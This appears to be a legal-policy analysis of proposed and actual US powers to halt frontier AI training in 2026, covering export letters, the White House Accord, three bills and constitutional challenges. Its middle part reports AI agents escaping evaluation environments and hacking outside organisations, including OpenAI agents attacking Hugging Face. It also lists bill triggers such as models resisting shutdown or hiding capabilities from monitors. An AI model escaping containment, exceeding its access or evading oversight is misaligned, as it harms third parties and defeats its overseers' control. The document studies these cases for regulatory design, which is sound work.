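ECRA is exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so Legion cannot win just by showing that the jailbreak was trivial. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that a challenge to an agency's power brought outside the ordinary review statutes succeeds only if the agency acted entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition. A debatable reading of "release" might not meet that test.

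Legion's choice of court may also hurt it, because the D.C. Circuit's deferential September ruling on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic binds the judge hearing the case.

Commerce lifted the order seven days after Legion sued. In 2020, TikTok needed nine days to get its first injunction. The government can now argue that the case is moot, meaning a court has nothing left to decide. Judges make exceptions when the government could resume the challenged conduct, or when a dispute is too short to litigate and likely to recur, and a 19-day order could plausibly qualify. Press and law firm reports had mentioned no ruling by early December 2026. If the judge dismisses the case as moot, no court will have tested Commerce's theory, and Commerce can use it again.

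A developer that received a similar letter could add a constitutional claim, which ECRA's exemption does not block. The California judge who found in August that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic called the department's measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Anthropic would have had some evidence for such a claim in June, because Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order and tied it to his department's dispute with the company.

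### What the same letter would do in Texas

Commerce's letter named two finished models and restricted who could receive them, but it did not forbid Anthropic to train anything. Anthropic's American staff could go on using both models and could have trained a successor. Its foreign staff could also have trained a successor, as long as the work did not expose them to either model.

A similar letter to the Texas company would shut out its foreign researchers and, on the assumptions used earlier, delay the run by about a week. The company has no customers to cut off yet. It also would not have to shut down for everyone, as Anthropic did, because employers must check their staff's immigration status and so know whom to exclude.

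This would not change even if the government won completely on remote access and a court held that every answer to a foreigner is an export. The only foreigners who could otherwise receive answers during a training run are researchers, and the company had already excluded them. The chips would adjust the weights without anyone releasing anything.

Reinforcement learning could create one exception. If the company let its model use the internet during training and the model wrote attack code and sent it to a server abroad, Commerce could call that an export under Rozenshtein's theory about answers. A letter could then require a licence for such traffic. The company could comply by disconnecting the cluster from the internet and training the model on simulated networks.

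The letter would work better as a threat. Officials could tell the directors on the first day that they intended to require a licence for every foreign user once the model was finished. The company would then be spending about $560 million on computing for a model it might be unable to sell abroad. Some boards would pause and negotiate, and Anthropic's promise to coordinate on future models shows that Commerce can win concessions about work it could not directly regulate. But short notice was part of Anthropic's difficulty in June. A company with 116 days' warning could build identity checks, sell to Americans on release day and sue over the licence requirement.

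### The framework that nobody has published

OpenAI responded quickly to the order against Anthropic. On 26 June, the day of the second letter, it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman wrote that he had planned open access and had changed the launch at the government's request. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the model's users. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, about twelve days after the limited one. No published order required the delay.

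Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that once companies have seen what happens to a developer that refuses a request, a programme is voluntary in name only. The centre is close to the Democrats, but critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours rapid technological progress, published a post by a writer who had predicted in early June that the executive order would lead to involuntary preapproval, and its *What Should Be Done* (2026) said events had proved him correct.

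The newsletter hightechir, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, describes how developers could come under pressure to join the framework even without threats. The tests that decide whether a model is covered are classified, so a developer can find out only by taking part. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, which gives developers a commercial reason to join. The newsletter also considers the possibility that nothing forces developers to take part and the framework becomes irrelevant.

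The executive order's clause on mandatory licensing only prevents officials from using that section of the order as the source of a power to license the development or release of models. It does not stop Commerce from using ECRA, so the June letter contradicted the administration's stated policy without violating the order. R Street reads the clause more broadly, saying that the order explicitly bars mandatory licensing and that the letter broke that promise.

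Calling the system "licensing" also overstates it. A developer that releases a model without first submitting it for review breaks no federal law, unlike a company that runs a reactor without a licence. The developer only risks receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. That risk is serious for a company with customers around the world but slight for one that uses its model only internally. The system does not cover training, because the review happens between the end of training and release.

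Most of the critics accept that the government should have some power. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. The Atlantic Council proposes that officials first make a written finding of broad, continuing harm, send it to congressional committees within 48 hours and let the order lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewal. Anthropic said in June that it wanted a statutory process for blocking unsafe deployments.

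The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information if what they share can trigger a restriction. This problem would be worse for a halt order, because a model in training has no outside users who might discover a dangerous ability. Officials would depend heavily on the developer to report it.

The framework was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked which models it covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters particularly to Britain, because its AI Security Institute tests American models only by agreement with their developers.

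### The White House Accord and the autumn of 2026

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls that track what their models can do, create teams to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors, and appoint an independent committee to oversee the teams. The agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. None of the four promises requires the companies to stop training if the auditors find something alarming.

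Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its task is to coordinate federal work to keep the United States ahead in AI, and the announcement gave it no new power over companies.

BIS meanwhile extended its use of letters, but for chips. The rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to certain people or places, according to WilmerHale. BIS also claimed that a 2023 rule had already forbidden companies to export chips to other countries in order to rent their computing power to Chinese firms. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* says this interpretation will surprise many of the companies involved. BIS is evidently willing to read old rules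 more broadly than its past advice suggested. But its theory depends on somebody exporting a chip or changing its use abroad, so it does not show that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. The November rule also removed the 2025 control on model weights, so Commerce would have to rely on the two provisions it cited in June to send another developer a similar letter.

In early December, government officials met AI companies to discuss the accord. According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the companies are to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, and the independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027. If the Texas run had started on 1 December, it would be more than half finished by that date.

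The accord could still have one legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often treated a broken public promise as deception. A signatory that advertised its outside auditors and never hired any might face a case. The Commission could order the company to stop making the claim or hire the auditors, but it would have no broken promise about training to act on.

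## Bills that would create a domestic stop power, July to December 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was internally evaluating an unreleased model's hacking ability in an environment that should have kept the agents off the internet. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

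A law written for released products would not have covered any of this. The model was being tested and had no customers, nobody had died, and for a week the company did not know what its software had done. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes similar incidents during testing at other developers. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three real organisations from outside evaluation environments, and a Meta model hacked another company after a testing mistake gave it internet access.

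Over the next ten weeks, members of Congress introduced three bills that would let the government shut down frontier AI in some form. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced theirs within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would rely on the Department of Homeland Security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would rely on the Commerce Department. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which would impose a pause by statute, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

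| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that offer others a system built with over $100 million of computing, and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Anyone who has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Anyone training a system with 10^25 operations or more |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | None: the pause is automatic |
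| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Congress, then a new department |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Until the department is staffed and has rules |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit, at once | District court in Washington, after a final order | A challenge to the statute |
| Heaviest penalties | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |

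### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Texas company would not be covered, because it has released nothing and earned nothing from its model. Homeland Security could change that. The bill tells the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and every year after that, so a later rule might bring in developers that have no customers yet. But the Secretary may not rewrite the list of incidents that justify an order, and that list causes more trouble. It has four entries:

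- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.)

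OpenAI sells other models, so it would probably be a covered company. Its agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone intending it, which fits the last entry even though nobody was hurt. OpenAI would argue that the attack happened during a structured test. Homeland Security would respond that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test, and that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Homeland Security has the better reading, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing penalties of $20 million a day would litigate the point. The sponsor's copy is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so the drafters did not have this case in mind.

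Oddly, the exclusion also means that a model that escaped during a safety evaluation might not qualify, while one that escaped during reinforcement learning plainly would, because reinforcement learning is not testing.

Even after a qualifying incident, the Secretary might not be able to stop a training run. The bill says an order may include stopping inference, cutting off users, suspending accounts and shutting the system down, but it does not mention training. The list is not exhaustive, and an order need only be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary could try adding a ban on further training. Even without such a ban, stopping all inference would end reinforcement learning, because the model has to run to attempt its tasks. It would not affect pre-training, when the model learns only from existing data.

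Lieu seems to have had the June order in mind. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), he complained that Commerce had awkwardly used an export law to hold back Anthropic's models. His bill would give officials a proper way to switch off a model that customers are using, but only after something had gone wrong.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

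Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. Development includes training, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. The computing total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the runs that OpenAI paused in August would count. The power would also cover the July evaluation, because testing is a form of internal use.

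The Texas company could make two arguments from the definitions. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the run takes nearly twelve days to reach that point. The model must also be "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce, and nobody is using a half-trained model. The Commerce Department would reply that a power to suspend development would be of little use if it applied only after development had ended. A court would probably agree, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding "or is being trained".

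An order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines more loosely than the name suggests, as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Under this wording the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be a year off. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean more than that. If the Secretary's broader reading prevailed, officials could act well before any harm and on rather thin evidence.

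Suppose that on day 30 of the Texas run, a test shows that the model gives useful, unpublished advice on making a pathogen deadlier. The Secretary could serve a provisional order that day, after only a preliminary determination and without a technical assessment. Commerce would normally have to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The company would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and rule. Commerce would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, the same standard that NRC staff must meet when they shut a reactor.

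If Commerce did nothing more, the provisional order would lapse after 45 days and the run would finish on day 161 instead of day 116. If the Secretary made a full written finding, a 90-day final order could follow. Each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Together, the provisional order and one final order could last 135 days, longer than the run itself.

The company could not ask a judge to review the facts behind the provisional order until Commerce issued a final one. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse instead, no court would ever rule on whether the evidence justified it, although the company would have lost time equal to almost two-fifths of its run. The bill lets courts hear constitutional claims at any time, but defines these as claims against the section itself or against the Secretary's structure or authority. That might not cover a developer's claim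 that the Secretary was punishing it for its opinions. Commerce could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts.

After a final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The judge could set the order aside as arbitrary, a ground that is not available against Commerce under ECRA.

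The drafters anticipated evasion. An order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of it and acted in concert with them, such as a data-centre operator. The Texas company could not continue by handing its checkpoint to a London subsidiary. The order would also cover any model made by fine-tuning the halted one, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. But the company would keep the checkpoint, because an order can suspend only development, deployment and internal use. The bill does count storing a dangerous model towards catastrophic risk, but Commerce would have to address the risk of theft indirectly, by lifting the suspension only if the company took specified security measures.

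Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to stop any other attempt. The government could no longer stretch the Defense Production Act or IEEPA for that purpose. But the limit would apply only to orders that rest substantially on that ground. In June Commerce cited the danger that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military intelligence, and it could make the same claim again. A Secretary who alleged a lesser danger would avoid the hearing, the deadlines and the written finding.

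### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the Texas run would be unlawful even if nobody ordered it to stop. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. The run passes 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. Its directors know from the start that it is meant to reach 10^27, so they could not claim to have crossed the threshold by accident.

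Nobody can say how long the pause would last. By Mark and Scher's count, a single significant federal rule can take 210 days or more, and before the new department could write one, Congress would have to fund it and the Senate would have to confirm its head. A President who disliked the department could refuse to staff it, though that would prolong the pause. He could also leave the pause in place and tell the Justice Department not to prosecute anyone for violating it.

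The pause would prevent a new model like the one in the July test, but it might not stop a developer from testing an unreleased model it had already trained. As The Standard describes it, the pause would also stop developers from fine-tuning models already on sale, even to repair a security flaw.

After the pause, the bill would create a system close to nuclear licensing. Developers would submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Regulators would have full access to each developer's facilities, systems and staff, and no company could build advanced AI without a federal charter, Scripps News reports. A company that broke the ban could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. This is the only one of the three bills that would take a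 checkpoint away from its developer.

The permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to apply than the pause, and its sponsors have already changed the definition. In Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September it covered AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the first announcement came on the day OpenAI released Astra, which OpenAI president Greg Brockman thought might be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people at most tasks. If he was right, the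 earlier wording could have banned a model that was just going on sale.

A developer cannot know on the first day of training whether a model will fall under either definition. The bill also bans certain "precursor" characteristics, which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Depending on how the text defines deception, the ban might cover models people already use, although Casar insisted that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". The criminal penalties apply to people who recklessly breach certain provisions, which would protect those who make honest mistakes but would also make the ban difficult to enforce before a training run had finished.

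### What a working stop power needs

Developers have publicly asked for less than any of these proposals. Amodei's June proposal for a power to block deployment would still let the Texas company finish its model and use it internally, and it was during internal use that OpenAI lost control of its agents. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark sounded bolder that month. According to Mandiner, he told the BBC that the company wanted to be able to take its foot off the accelerator and reach the brake. Sanders' office complained that companies had promised to stop if their models became unsafe but had taken no meaningful steps to back this up. The complaint was unfair to OpenAI after its August pause, although OpenAI had itself chosen when to stop and when to restart.

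The AI Kill Switch Act does not cover the Texas run, mainly because it regulates companies with customers. A statute that covers training has to be based on the amount of computation, either requiring approval for runs above a certain size or letting officials suspend them. A company must estimate its computing before it can book chips and electricity, so it would know in advance whether such a law applied, but it has no similar estimate of whether its model will be superintelligent.

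Any figure in the statute will become outdated, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to take these gains into account but lets them only raise its computing threshold, even though the gains are a reason to lower it. The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars, so its reach also depends on chip prices. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for 1.8 × 10^26 operations on the example company's chips, and if prices halved it would pay for twice as many. A cheaper but equally capable model could then fall outside the law until the Secretary updated the definition. The Sanders bill would require the new department to adjust its threshold every year. Officials need to be able to raise or lower the threshold, and because a lower one also covers harmless models, they would need a quick way to exempt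 those.

Officials need to be able to act on evidence such as a failed test, and to learn about the test in the first place, because an order that must wait for an incident cannot prevent the first serious one. Under Lieu's bill, inspectors check compliance after an order, which is too late to discover the danger. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to commission yearly audits, but section 8 gives Commerce no inspection power. The full access in the Sanders bill would work much better, especially if it began with the plans that developers submit before training. But OpenAI spent a week without knowing that its own agents were the attackers, which suggests that even full access has limits.

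Lieu's bill would let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would treat five days without a reply as a refusal. The company could also go straight to the D.C. Circuit, but the order would have no end date. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire, but for up to 45 days the courts could not examine the evidence. Congress could improve on both bills by combining Lieu's direct access to a judge with the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates, and leaving the order in force while the judge considers it. NRC shutdowns work roughly this way, except that the company must finish contesting the order within the agency before going to court.

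The penalties also have to exceed the value of continuing to train. The Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine is far too small. Disobeying an order would cost the Texas company as much as its whole computing budget after 28 days under Lieu's bill and after 56 days under the FRONTIER bill. A very rich developer might still pay, which is the argument for the prison terms in the FRONTIER and Sanders bills.

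Critics of a stop power have good reason to worry about political misuse, given the June order against Anthropic's models and a California judge's finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce, whose office sent the June letters. The Secretary would have to state in the order what would end it and notify congressional committees within three days. But only final orders would be published, so the public might never hear of a provisional order that lapsed. The Secretary could also pick the hearing officer, and section 8 would not require Commerce to treat similar models alike.

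Developers are worse off now than they would be under the bill, as its supporters can point out, since Commerce cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June without a hearing or a published explanation. The gaps in section 8 are still worth closing. Congress could require the Secretary to explain why an order covers one company's model and not a rival's with comparable test results, and could give the hearings to judges whom the Secretary cannot choose or dismiss.

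### Competition with China

President Trump objects that a halt would help China. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and that the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to Roll Call. Others, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a fair answer to companies that would rather regulate themselves, but it does not address the concern about China. The bill addresses that concern by directing the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects elsewhere, though the domestic pause would not wait for either.

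How much a halt would shrink the American lead depends on how many developers it stops. A national pause of unknown length could use up whatever lead American companies have. A FRONTIER order would stop one developer's model, initially for 45 days at most, while its American rivals went on training. If Trump is right about the size of the lead, it is large enough to absorb that delay. If the lead is only a few months, repeated renewals against the strongest American developer might erase it, and the Secretary would have to weigh that risk against the danger the model poses.

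Some supporters of regulation share part of the concern. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the problem seriously but said a more measured approach was necessary. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted the two governments to agree on basic inspections and safety standards. A domestic inspection system would help with such an agreement, since the United States could hardly ask to inspect Chinese training runs if it could not inspect its own.

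### Prospects in the new Congress

Congress had passed none of the three bills by early December 2026. All of them expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

In September the Associated Press judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Its supporters included current employees of the companies it would stop. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Sanders and Casar wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats did win both, and Representative Yassamin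 Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the bill, has called for a pause and a ban to lead the party's agenda from the first day.

Trump can still veto it. He told the UN that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence", and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override him. The Democratic majority is also divided, and its members have backed proposals ranging from Lieu's narrow shutdown rule to a nationwide pause.

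The other two bills have a better chance of passing because they have Republican co-authors. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Lieu can now press for his own bill from a leadership post. The FRONTIER Act's prospects are less secure, because Trahan could lose Obernolte's support by letting states keep stricter rules.

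Section 8 might have a better chance of becoming law without the rest of the FRONTIER Act. Section 8 takes up about 17 pages and needs little from the other sections except definitions, so Congress could attach it to a defence or spending bill that Trump has other reasons to sign. He also wants a federal law that overrides state AI rules, and Democrats could offer him part of one in exchange for Section 8.

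## Constitutional limits on a statute that stops training

Suppose Congress passes a version of the FRONTIER Act's emergency power that plainly covers a run still in progress. On day 30 of the Texas run, a test shows that the half-trained model can break into the control systems of a power grid, and the Secretary of Commerce halts the training for 45 days. The company can no longer argue that no law authorises the order, and under Justice Jackson's scheme from the steel case, the government's power is at its greatest. The company would have to show that the Constitution forbids either the statute or the way the Secretary used it.

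### A run that never leaves Texas

Congress can legislate only under a power the Constitution gives it. Most federal regulation of business relies on the Commerce Clause, which covers trade among the states and with foreign countries. A company challenging the statute would argue that it is training one model in one building and has sold nothing. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity.

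*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) is a much worse precedent for the company. Two Californian patients used marijuana that one of them grew at home and the other got free from local growers, as state law allowed. The justices held by 6 to 3 that Congress could forbid it anyway. Congress may regulate a local activity if all such activity together substantially affects an interstate market, and judges ask only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking so. That test is easier to meet for a $560 million training run on imported chips, meant to produce a model for sale across the country, than for a few home-grown plants.

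The company would almost certainly lose this argument. Strip mine owners made a similar one in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), claiming that digging up land was a local matter, and lost without a dissent. A university group that trained a model purely for research would have a slightly stronger case, but the patients in *Raich* also sold nothing, and they lost.

### How precisely Congress must define the danger

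Congress may let an agency fill in a statute's details, but it may not give the agency the power to make law. The test is whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied that test to a law that makes phone companies pay for subsidised service to rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress had set no maximum and required only that the payments be "sufficient". The majority upheld the law, reasoning that a sufficient amount is neither too little nor too much. It added that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decision will affect the whole economy.

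The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935. One let the President ban the transport of certain petroleum products without any criterion for when to do so. A one-line law saying that the Secretary "may prohibit the training of AI models" would look uncomfortably similar. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk using minimum figures for casualties and damage. That is far more specific than the instruction to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health", which the Court upheld in 2001.

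The company would point out that those figures measure the size of the harm but not its probability. A "foreseeable and material" risk could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, so the Secretary would be deciding how much danger the country should accept from a major industry. The government could reply that the clean-air law also left officials to decide how much risk to accept, since no level of ozone is perfectly safe and they had to choose one.

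The government would very probably win. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes that four justices had shown interest in a stricter nondelegation rule six years earlier, but only three dissented in this case. The Fifth Circuit had ruled against the government before the Supreme Court reversed it, but the company would be suing in Washington, outside that circuit.

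### What the encryption cases protect

The First Amendment, which forbids laws abridging the freedom of speech, gives the company a stronger argument. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export strong encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

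*Junger v. Daley* (2000) still binds courts in the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. A year later the Second Circuit relied on that distinction between what code expresses and what it does in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. It upheld an order forbidding a hackers' magazine to post a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

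Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their code, whereas a halt order would only forbid the Texas company from running its training code, leaving it free to print the code and lecture about it. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which instruct a machine and nobody discusses number by number. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect, but the panel expressed no opinion on object code, so the comparison supports the government less than they suggest.

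### Whether training is speech

The company's stronger argument concerns the finished model's output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in protected expression when they choose and arrange other people's posts. A developer makes comparable choices during training, when it rewards some answers and discourages others. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) builds on that case to argue for the most demanding standard of review.

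Scholars and advocates disagree about whether a model's output is speech at all:

- TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues for full protection, noting that the justices have protected flag burning and lies about military honours.
- Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, claims protection for many chatbot outputs.
- Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, answers that nobody is communicating through them.
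- Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, add that models have no intentions, so users cannot claim a right to receive what they produce.
- The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* explores a middle course borrowed from copyright law, which protects work only where a human contributed something expressive.

Courts have not decided whether AI output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The parties later settled the case.

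Even if a model's outputs are speech, training is one step removed from them. The company could compare its cluster to a printing press. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. But a limit measured in computing operations can cover a model of protein structures as well as a chatbot. According to Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, supporters of a ban on training above a certain size would probably defend it as a limit on computation, not expression.

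The government could also cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York had closed an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The closure also stopped the sale of books, but the Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem because the law was aimed at prostitution. A training run contains some expression, in the code and in the choices about how the model should answer, but the order forbids running the chips, which is mostly conduct.

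### How closely a court would look

A cautious judge might avoid deciding whether training is speech. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to the law forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok, and upheld the law anyway. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law did not depend on what anyone said in the videos. Under that standard, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The D.C. Circuit (2024) had upheld the TikTok law even under strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

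The justices also accepted Congress's prediction that China might use TikTok's data, without proof that it had done so. That would help the Commerce Department defend an order meant to prevent harm that has not happened yet. The Texas company would answer that the Court called its holding inherently narrow and relied on a foreign adversary's control of the app. The company's only foreign owner is a fund with a 5% stake.

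The standard of review could depend on which test the model failed. Breaking into a power grid is an act, so the government could easily defend a halt based on that result as content-neutral. If the model instead gave useful advice on making a pathogen deadlier, the danger would lie in what it told people, and a judge might apply strict scrutiny. The government could still win, as it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups. Mark and Scher emphasise that the government did not have to prove that either group in the case was planning an imminent attack.

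The company would also call the order a prior restraint, since it stops the model before the public has seen any of its output. The government can seldom justify one. In the Pentagon Papers case, two justices whose votes the newspapers needed would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A judge did block publication of the hydrogen bomb article, but such rulings are rare. Mark and Scher think an outright moratorium comes close to a prior restraint if the First Amendment covers AI. They are more confident about licensing, if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if officials carry the burden of justifying a refusal.

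For the grid test, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and uphold the 45-day halt. An order meant to punish the company for its opinions would fail under any standard. The California ruling on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that judges will look for that motive.

### Who pays for the idle chips

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the government seizes nothing. Under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

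At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the cluster of 100,000 chips does $4.8 million of computing a day, so the company loses $216 million of computing in a 45-day halt if it finds no other use for the chips. Courts compare the loss with the value of the whole property. If the chips last five years, their computing is worth about $8.8 billion, and the halt removes 2.5% of it. A halt of 135 days, the length of a provisional and a final order together, would remove 7.4%. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a Los Angeles brickmaker whose land had lost more than 90% of its value.

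The company would want the court to look only at the unfinished model, on which it has spent $144 million by day 30, because the loss would be total if the order made that model worthless. But the company keeps the checkpoint and can resume training from it after 45 days. The main damage may be commercial, because a model that would have led the market could arrive second, and judges tend to treat lost market position as too speculative to compensate.

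A company's expectations would depend on when it started training. A company stopped in the middle of a run would have a better claim than one that started after the statute passed and so knew the risk, though developers have been publicly discussing government pauses since 2023.

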